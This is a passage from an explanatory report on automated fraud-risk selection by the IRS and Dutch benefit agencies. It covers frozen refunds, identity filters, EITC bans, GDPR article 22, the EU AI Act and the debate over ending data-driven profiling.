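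Criminal Investigation did not count its freezes. The National Taxpayer Advocate estimated that there were roughly 328,000 in fiscal year 2004, of which 118,000 followed a finding of fraud in that year's return. Most of the others were automatic, triggered by an earlier finding. Only about 56,000 cases went to the IRS's auditors, so most of these taxpayers never had an audit in which to present their evidence. Even when an auditor decided a taxpayer was right, Criminal Investigation could still refuse to release the money.

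A taxpayer who phoned about her refund generally learned nothing for 180 days. The IRS counted those days from her first call, not from the freeze, so someone who waited three months before calling had to wait another six months.

People with foreign income could not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), so an IRS program froze EITC refunds if the employer had a foreign address. A large American employer had used a foreign post office box more than 35 years earlier. The computer retrieved the old address and froze the refunds of over 2,300 employees. The IRS's Criminal Investigation division did not find the error until the employees complained to the Taxpayer Advocate's office.

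### How many of the frozen refunds were legitimate?

The Advocate's researchers randomly sampled 473 frozen-refund cases that her office had closed, of which 398 had a final decision. They counted a taxpayer as innocent only if the IRS paid the full refund, so they counted anyone who had made an honest mistake as a fraud case.

| Cases with a decision | Number | Full refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All frozen refunds | 398 | 263 (66%) |
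| First-time finding of fraud, in the current return | 142 | 65 (46%) |
| Earlier finding of fraud | 189 | 149 (79%) |

Another 57 people received part of their refund. The automatic freezes had the worst record, as one would expect if the IRS relied on an old suspicion instead of looking at the new return.

Those who eventually received their full refund had a median income of $13,330 and a median refund of $3,519, about a quarter of a year's income. The median wait was 37 weeks. About three-quarters of the whole sample had claimed the EITC.

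The IRS objected that innocent people are much more likely to ask the Advocate for help, so her sample exaggerated the problem. It also objected that she had included returns still awaiting a final finding. The second objection largely doesn't apply to the 46% figure, which covers only cases in which Criminal Investigation had concluded that the current return was fraudulent.

The Advocate's answer to the first was weaker. She cited a 2004 study by her office of people who had lost the EITC in an audit and then asked the IRS to reconsider. Those who had ignored the original audit letters or answered late turned out to be entitled to the credit as often as those who had answered on time. But everyone in the study had eventually come forward, so it is weak evidence about people who never do.

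Even if the IRS was right about the sample, the program did considerable harm. In fiscal year 2005, the Advocate's office closed 26,206 of these cases, with the taxpayer receiving full relief in 14,658. If nobody else had been entitled to a frozen refund, those 14,658 cases would be between 4% and 5% of the estimated freezes in a year. The true share is between that and the 66% in the sample, and the IRS had not collected the data to narrow the range.

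The IRS defended the program by citing the money it saved, about $2.1 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2004. Two returns in a single scheme accounted for $1.8 billion of that.

Like the people in the Dutch fraud register, these taxpayers could lose money for years because of a suspicion they did not know about. The financial harm was more limited, because a freeze withheld a refund but did not create a debt. The IRS also changed course much sooner. In February 2006 it agreed to notify people when it froze their refunds and to let them present evidence, according to Nina Olson, the Advocate at the time, in *Olson Pleased With Steps Toward Improving Questionable Refund Program* (2006).

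### Half of the returns stopped by today's identity filters are legitimate

The IRS still holds refunds based on automated filters. For the 2025 filing season, it had 76 filters for identity theft, in which a criminal files a return in someone else's name to collect the refund. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an average of 59% of the returns selected by the identity theft filters from 2018 to 2022 were legitimate, as were 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024.

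In 2024 the filters stopped 2.4 million legitimate returns, or 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed. Because identity theft is rare, a filter can stop only a small share of honest taxpayers, yet they can still make up about half of the people it stops. An employee who sees only the stopped returns should therefore not treat a flag as strong evidence.

One change to the filters shows what it costs to catch more fraud. In 2024 the IRS began to apply some of them to a group of taxpayers it had previously left out. TIGTA gives the totals and percentages for this group, from which the other figures follow:

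| Returns selected in this group | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 78,000 | 263,000 |
| Legitimate | about 17,000 (22%) | about 131,500 (50%) |
| Not shown to be legitimate | about 61,000 | about 131,500 |

The IRS stopped about 70,000 more suspect returns and about 114,000 more legitimate ones.

These taxpayers are better off than those in the 2005 report, because the IRS now tries to clear them and tells them what to do if it can't. It resolved 955,000 selections in 2024 and 2025 using its own data, without writing to the taxpayer. The other taxpayers received a letter asking them to confirm their identity online, by phone, by post or in person. After they did so, the IRS took an average of 13 days to process the return. TIGTA did not measure how long the identity check took.

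If a taxpayer does not confirm her identity, the IRS stops processing the return and marks her account for identity theft. By late December 2024, it had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns selected that year. Another 2.4 million were legitimate, which leaves roughly 1.8 million in neither group. Some probably came from honest people who had not seen or understood the letter.

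The IRS argues, reasonably, that the check is less of a burden than having a criminal's return on one's account. The IRS estimates that victims wait about 18 months for it to resolve their cases, while the Advocate, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds*, puts the wait at nearly two years. At the end of fiscal year 2025, 316,000 such cases were still open.

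### What happens when nobody answers an audit letter?

The IRS can also decide a correspondence audit against a taxpayer without anyone having seen her evidence. If she does not reply to the request for proof, the examiner proposes to deny the credit and sends her a form explaining why. The IRS then sends a notice of deficiency, a formal letter stating how much more tax it says she owes. She has 90 days to take the case to the Tax Court. If she does nothing, the IRS's decision stands, and she loses the refund or must repay what she has already received.

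If a taxpayer does not reply, examiners do not have to try to reach her in another way, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Taxpayers Can Lose Thousands When the IRS Doesn't Follow Its Own Procedures* (2024). At least a quarter of the Dependent Database audits in the years GAO studied ended because the taxpayer did not reply. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2023) was still trying to find out why so many people never do.

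Denying the credit is defensible when the IRS has asked for proof and received none, because the taxpayer is the one claiming money. Her silence means she has not proved her claim, but it is much weaker evidence that she was dishonest.

### Banned for two years without a reply

The IRS nevertheless uses silence to justify banning people from claiming the EITC. Since 1997 it has been able to impose a two-year ban on anyone who claimed the credit through "reckless or intentional disregard" of the rules. In 2016 it gained the same power over two other credits, one for families with children and one for students. Neither an honest mistake nor negligence is enough for a ban.

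IRS lawyers advised in 2002 that failing to answer a request for proof does not in itself show reckless or intentional disregard. The IRS later added the same guidance to its manual, Tax Notes reported. But the IRS can also impose a ban automatically, without an examiner's review, if a case meets certain criteria, such as an earlier audit of the same credit. Failure to respond counts towards an automatic ban.

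The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of the Two-Year Bans* (2023) examined a representative random sample of 352 of the 3,153 bans the IRS had proposed over 20 months. In 162 cases (46%), the taxpayer had never responded to the audit. For 16% of those taxpayers, the post office had returned the letters as undeliverable.

The IRS had imposed 123 of the bans automatically, 72 of them on people who had not responded. Those 72 bans make up a fifth of the sample and are the clearest case of a sanction without a proper check, because no examiner had heard from the taxpayers or considered what they were thinking when they claimed the credit.

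Examiners needed a manager's approval for the 229 bans they handled, but did not get it for 174 of them. Including the automatic bans, which required no approval, 297 of the 352 people (84%) lost their right to the credit without a manager agreeing to it. In 161 cases, the examiner recorded no reason for the ban in the working papers.

The office had found similar failures twice before:

| | 2013 study | 2019 study | 2023 study |
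| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxpayer did not take part in the audit | – | 19% | 46% |
| No manager's approval where required | 69% | 53–54% | 76% |
| Inadequate explanation of the ban | almost 90% | 82–84% | 81% |

The figures are given as ranges because the office's summaries of the 2019 study differ slightly. The 2013 figure for explanations also covers the examiner's papers, while the later figures cover only the form sent to the taxpayer. The explanation was often a standard sentence saying that the taxpayer had disregarded the rules, without mentioning anything she had done.

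The IRS's best argument for a ban is that someone who lost the credit in an earlier audit should already know the rules. In 107 of the 352 cases, however, the IRS had not previously denied the same credit for the same reason. A mother who lost the credit because her income was too high has not learned from that how to prove where her child lives. More than half of the earlier denials were also at least three years old. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS replied that it should not set a time limit because some people do not file every year. That explains why the IRS considers old audits, but it does not explain why an audit about one rule is treated as a warning about another.

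The automatic bans do not depend on a risk score. Olson told Tax Analysts in 2013 that the IRS was using an "if, then" chart instead of determining what the taxpayer had intended. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2022) objected more generally that a computer cannot assess a person's state of mind, so an employee has to investigate the facts. Dutch officials made a similar mistake with the "intent or gross negligence" label, inferring bad faith from the size of a debt.

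Bans are rare. In fiscal year 2023, the IRS started more than 180,000 EITC audits and imposed 2,724 bans, up from 1,850 bans in 2019. The people banned had a median income of $18,501 and lost an average of about $4,100 in each year of the ban.

A ban is also hard to undo. If a banned taxpayer claims the credit anyway, Tax Notes explains, the IRS can deny it without an audit as a "math error", a shortcut meant for obvious mistakes. The taxpayer then has 60 days to object. She can also ask the IRS to reconsider the original audit, but few people do. Almost a third of the people in the 2019 study who asked for this got back some or all of the credit, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Erroneously claiming certain refundable tax credits could lead to being banned*. Even when the IRS allowed the whole credit, it almost never removed the ban.

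### Does a supervisor have to approve a penalty?

Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code generally requires a supervisor to approve a penalty in writing before the IRS can assess it. The rule does not apply to penalties that a computer calculates automatically. That exception suits penalties that depend only on dates and amounts, but it is harder to justify for negligence penalties, which require judging whether someone took reasonable care.

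The exception can also leave the people who most need a review without one. An employee has to read any explanation a taxpayer sends in, but if she sends nothing, a computer may process the case through to a penalty without an employee or a supervisor looking at it.

The National Taxpayer Advocate's 71 proposals for Congress in the *2026 Purple Book* (2025) include a law requiring an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it. She also wants the approval to come before the IRS proposes a penalty. Otherwise, an examiner could threaten a penalty to make a taxpayer settle before any supervisor had seen the case. She describes a bill, H.R. 5346, that would require earlier approval for certain penalties.

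The requirement that managers approve bans is only IRS policy, which the agency could weaken or drop at any time, as the National Taxpayer Advocate (2024) points out. The ban studies show that such a policy does little to protect people on low incomes when nobody enforces it. Making the requirement law would let taxpayers rely on it in court, though this would help only those whose cases reach court.

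### Going to court before paying

The notice of deficiency lets a taxpayer dispute the IRS's decision in the Tax Court without paying first. This is essential for EITC claimants, few of whom could pay several thousand dollars and then sue to get it back.

There is some evidence that going to court works for taxpayers who do it. MacNabb (2012), in *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded the Taxpayer Was Entitled to Earned Income Tax Credit*, examined cases in which the IRS conceded after the taxpayer had gone to court. The IRS rarely conceded because of the risk of losing, which suggests that it usually came to accept the claim itself. It could have done so during the audit and spared the taxpayer a court case. In almost a fifth of the cases, someone else had claimed the same child, and MacNabb thought these taxpayers might need more time to collect documents. The study cannot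 show how many people with equally good claims never went to court.

A taxpayer who misses the 90-day deadline because of a medical emergency may also lose this protection, which another bill, H.R. 5349, would change. It is unclear whether the Tax Court can review a ban, even when it can decide whether the taxpayer was entitled to the credit in the audited year. The Advocate has for years asked Congress to settle this question, and does so again in the *2026 Purple Book*.

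People whose refunds the IRS froze in the early 2000s often received no notice of deficiency, so they had to sue in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims, which many could not afford. The IRS would have had to prove any accusation of fraud in court, but it could freeze a refund without going to court. The National Taxpayer Advocate still wants Congress to let the Tax Court hear refund cases and to enable clinics that represent low-income taxpayers to provide more help.

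### What the Advocate can and cannot do

The Advocate's office can take up an individual's case with the rest of the IRS, and it got many frozen refunds released. But it could do so only with Criminal Investigation's agreement, and the 180-day rule usually prevented its staff from telling taxpayers what was wrong. Taxpayers also had to know the office existed to get its help. The office received 28,639 of these cases in fiscal year 2005, up from 5,509 three years earlier.

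The National Taxpayer Advocate's studies have had more effect when Congress or the IRS's leaders acted on them. The IRS announced changes to the refund program about a month after the 2005 report. The Advocate's office says Congress has enacted about 53 of its proposals. One of them, signed into law in November 2025, requires clearer math-error notices, which should help people whose claims the IRS denies during a ban.

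On the bans, the IRS made some changes to its manual after the 2013 study but rejected all five recommendations from the 2023 one, including one to make more attempts to reach people before treating their silence as disregard of the rules. The Advocate cannot overrule the IRS, and she is still asking Congress for the right to hire her own lawyers and for clearer access to IRS files and meetings.

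## What must a human reviewer now do before acting on a risk score?

Under the current Dutch reading of EU privacy law, a reviewer must know how the agency selected a file and check whether the suspicion behind it holds for the person concerned. This reading comes from the *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Reviewers at the Benefits Office could not have done this in 2015, because nobody told them why the model had flagged a file. US law protects taxpayers mainly after the IRS has selected them, through a supervisor's approval or the Tax Court, while European law also limits what a public body may leave to a computer.

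### When does a computer take the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke the right.

The ban has exceptions. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rely on profiling, such as adjusting a student grant when a parent's income changes. A fully automated decision based on profiling needs a specific law with its own safeguards.

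A European directive from 1995 already contained a similar rule, so parents had some formal protection throughout the scandal. But a reviewer decided each flagged claim, which made it easy to regard the decision as one made by a human.

The Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

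The SCHUFA ruling would probably have made little difference to ordinary childcare reviews. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says banks almost always follow the SCHUFA score, whereas Dutch reviewers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the cases the model flagged. In an ordinary review, the model determined who was checked, so the legal question is whether that selection was itself a decision with serious effects. The ruling is a much better fit for the few CAF investigations that officials requested because of high scores.

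### Is selection for a check serious enough?

On 12 March 2024 the state advocate, the Dutch government's outside lawyer, advised the government on automated selection tools for tax returns and benefit applications. The state secretary responsible for taxation then asked the data protection authority whether the handling of tax returns needed new legislation. The authority replied in October, without investigating how the tax administration used the tools.

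The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens interprets "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for a person. It also counts very simple rules as profiling. Selecting claims above a certain amount is profiling if the agency does so because it assumes that large claims are risky, but not if it does so because a different legal rate applies above that amount. On this view, both the high-amount check and the risk-classification model were profiling.

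The authority is more lenient about the effects of selection. It considers that these are not normally serious enough for article 22 to apply when a person has to send more information, wait longer for a tax assessment, or face a greater chance that the agency will find a real mistake. The effects can become serious if selection leads to repeated checks in later years, if the agency shares the result, or if certain groups face a substantially higher risk of corrections and investigations.

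A late childcare benefit payment can leave someone short of money, which a late tax assessment rarely does. The model's flag held up the payment before a reviewer had opened the file, and the State Secretary for Finance acknowledged that the delay could cause new applicants financial difficulties. There is therefore a good case that the flag alone had a significant effect on them.

The office could have avoided this effect by continuing to pay during the review, but under all-or-nothing recovery, that could have left parents worse off. A parent who received €1,000 a month during a three-month review would have owed another €3,000 if the reviewer then found a small gap in her payments.

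The size of the repayment is harder to assess, because the authority considers that a correct decision that applies the law equally to everyone in the same situation does not normally affect people "significantly". In 2015 the highest court accepted all-or-nothing recovery, so the office could have defended a €12,000 demand as the correct result. But if two parents had each paid €200 too little and only one was reviewed, only she would have had to repay €12,000. Parents could answer with the authority's point about a substantially higher risk for certain groups, since the model mainly selected single parents on low incomes.

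### What the reviewer has to know

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an agency may select cases automatically without a special law if it meets five conditions:

- It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
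- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the agency stores or shares the result for other purposes.
- The person can find out about the selection.

Human intervention is meaningful only if the reviewer can judge whether the selection was right in that case. If the tax administration selects a first-time homeowner because first-time homeowners often make mistakes on their returns, the reviewer must at least check whether this homeowner has made one. She must also know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it influences the final decision. If the computer in effect decides that someone will receive a home visit, and the official does not know how the selection works, the authority regards the decision as fully automated.

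Although a person looked at every flagged file, the Benefits Office would probably have failed this test in 2015 because its reviewers did not know why the files were flagged. However, the test is the regulator's opinion, and a court could disagree.

The European privacy regulators' 2018 guidelines, which the authority also uses, add that the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Dutch reviewers could clear a claim, but they had no say over all-or-nothing recovery. They also needed enough time to look for evidence in the parent's favour, but the guidelines set no minimum review time.

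An agency can explain a flag to reviewers and still withhold the score. Such an explanation is easier to give for a rule about homeowners than for a few dozen indicators whose weights depend on each other. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states that an agency cannot use a selection rule if its criteria cannot properly be tested, and gives the weights in a neural network as an example of such criteria. The old model's scorecards listed the points for each indicator, but a reviewer cannot easily check a list of points against a parent's circumstances.

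Even if reviewers had known why a parent was flagged, the check could still have ruined that parent financially. The authority allows a reviewer to examine the whole file and correct errors unrelated to the flag. In 2015, a reviewer could have found the original suspicion wrong and still reclaimed €12,000 because of a €200 gap.

The duty to inform the parent might have helped more. The agency must normally tell people why it selected them by the time it announces its decision. It can give a vaguer explanation if the details would undermine fraud control, but only under a specific law, and the authority knew of no such law in 2024. Under this duty, the office would have had to put a reason in writing in 2015, and the parent could have disputed it in an objection or in court.

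The authority also wants agencies to give people a hearing before a computer issues a surprising or relatively large demand that they must pay quickly. Dutch administrative law generally lets agencies skip this step for financial decisions, on the assumption that they can fully undo a mistake later. But a refund does not give a low-income parent back the childcare place or job she has already lost.

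### Does the AI Act cover benefit checks?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Agencies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

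The act's high-risk uses include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. It is less clear whether this covers a model that only selects claims for review. The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not those that profile people, so an agency could not rely on that exemption for a model like the Dutch one. Selecting tax returns for audit is not a listed high-risk use. Systems that only apply rules written entirely by people fall outside the act's definition of AI, regardless of the harm they cause.

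Under the original text, the high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for this group of systems until December 2027 at the latest.

In 2015 these rules would have most helped the officials who saw the scores, such as the CAF investigators. Training might have taught them that a high score often meant a single parent on a low income. Training would have done less for ordinary reviewers, whose main problem was the lack of an explanation they could question.

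### The models that came next

In 2020 the Benefits Office began developing a "treatment choice model" (*behandelkeuzemodel*) to replace the risk-classification model. Staff chose fixed indicators based on their experience instead of reusing the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. One indicator is a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the tenant does not know which figure to enter. An application that meets at least one indicator can go to a reviewer.

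According to the Dutch State Secretary for Finance, the reviewer knows which indicator flagged the application and tells the applicant. The response can be a correction, a letter or personal help. In September 2021 the benefits office decided to test this approach on 500 rent benefit applications, and it was still a pilot in February 2022.

The office had another model that parliament did not know about. It uses risk scores to predict which parents will have trouble paying in six months' time, so that the office can offer them help. In November 2021 the State Secretary for Finance failed to mention this model when answering a question about self-learning models, and corrected the omission three months later.

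| | Risk-classification model | Treatment choice model | Model for payment problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it looks for | Applications likely to contain errors | Applications with something unusual | Parents likely to have trouble paying |
| How it selects | Score based on past reviews | One or more fixed indicators | Score based on past large recoveries |
| What happens next | A check, while the requested change waits | Help, a letter or a check, started within a month | An offer of help, which the parent may refuse |

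The model for payment problems uses eight indicators, including benefit debts, the parent's own contribution and the number of children in childcare. The old model used similar information. Selection by the new model has no automatic effect on the parent's benefit and does not lead to extra checks, so an official who deferred to it would at worst offer help to someone who did not need it.

The treatment choice model would have helped a reviewer in 2015 by giving her a specific question to ask. If the rent had changed three times, she could have asked for the lease instead of searching the whole file for something wrong. But the indicators come from staff experience, as the old model's nationality indicator partly did, so they may also reproduce staff prejudices.

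### Changes to the repayment rules

The government responded to the 2024 inquiry in the *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid en Ministerie van Financiën, 5 December 2024). The Benefits Office no longer used all-or-nothing recovery, could reduce the amount it reclaimed, and had a procedure that let people respond before it made a decision. The government also planned to abolish fines for omissions that could be honest mistakes.

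Ending all-or-nothing recovery would have changed the outcome of a 2015 review more than any of the rules on algorithms. The parent with the €200 gap would have owed only €182, even if the reviewer had trusted the flag completely. A chance to respond first would also have helped parents whose documents the office had lost.

The Benefits Office had stopped its intensive supervision in 2019 and 2020 because the safeguards were inadequate, and it was restarting a revised version in phases. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment and Ministry of Finance described automated selection as unavoidable for organisations that handle so many cases. The Benefits Office and two other benefit agencies were also using random checks to guard against biased models.

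Adding random files to those the model selects may also make reviewers less suspicious. Suppose 63 of every 100 files the model selects contain an error, compared with 10 of every 100 random files. If a reviewer receives 50 random files for every 100 from the model, the share with errors falls from 63% to 45%. But if she knows which files are random, she may become less suspicious only of those.

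### Student grants and a rule that was easy to understand

Knowing how a selection rule works does not always reveal what is wrong with it. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a simple algorithm to help check whether students were receiving grants they were not entitled to. It gave higher scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm scored more than 350,000 students and contributed to indirect discrimination against those with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

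A reviewer could have quickly learned the algorithm's three criteria and checked where a student really lived. But even a reviewer who met the regulator's standard for understanding the algorithm could have missed the discrimination, because it became visible only when someone compared thousands of students. Managers have to make that comparison, and the regulator requires periodic checks to ensure that they do.

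Privacy law makes the comparison difficult because it restricts collecting data on ethnic origin. Holstege and colleagues tested a way around this on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the "high risk" classification varies most. It then uses separate data to test whether the most unusual group differs from the rest.

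The group with the highest bias contained more students who were in vocational education, lived close to their parents and were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This is unsurprising, since the algorithm awarded points for education, distance and age. The researchers could link the pattern to migration background only because the national statistics office supplied grouped figures on students' origins. Without them, an agency would know which students to look at more closely, but not whether it was discriminating by origin. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts.

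### The call to stop

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission, recommended that the government stop its current use of data-driven profiling. The cabinet had set up the commission partly because of the childcare benefits scandal. *Principes voor profilering* (2026) argues that such profiling often leads to discrimination, that historical data carry old prejudices into new models, and that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. It recommends checking people at random or checking everyone.

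If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to prove that the practice has no directly or indirectly discriminatory effects. According to the minister's summary, published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government would also have to show that the method is suitable and effective. This would reverse the burden of proof in the scandal, when parents had to disprove a suspicion and the office did not have to show that its model worked.

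Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much profiling the law already forbids. Direct distinctions based on race are illegal. A working group on a national standard for profiling could not agree on indirect distinctions, such as a postcode rule that mostly selects people from one ethnic group. The majority view is that these could in theory be objectively justified. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme reports that Amnesty International and two other organisations replied that no such justification exists in practice when the government profiles people for risk.

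The commission's final report in June repeated the call to stop and cited DUO as a warning (Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’*, 2026). The day after the Advalvas article appeared, a member of parliament proposed that the government carry out the May recommendations (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). Parliament rejected the motion on 16 June, with only six parties in favour (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026). The halt therefore remains advice, and agencies may still use profiling within the existing rules.

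Random selection would have removed one cause of deference in 2015, because reviewers could not have taken a case's selection as a sign of risk. The model led to about 4,300 childcare reviews a year among roughly 583,000 households, so a random draw of the same size would have given each household about a 1 in 136 chance of review each year. Many more of the parents under review would have been couples with good incomes, and some of them could have afforded a lawyer, which might have exposed the harshness of all-or-nothing recovery sooner.

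The office would probably have found fewer errors, although nobody knows how many fewer. Checking everyone is realistic for facts that a computer can compare with official records, such as income, but not for receipts and contracts. At 4,300 reviews a year, the office would have needed more than a century to check every household once.

Random selection also leaves the later decisions to officials. In October 2026 Dutch media reported on an internal analysis by the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. According to the analysis, the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The board had received the analysis in December (Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*), and the minister wants a thorough investigation. If the bias arose when officials decided on the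 fines, choosing the files at random would not have prevented it.
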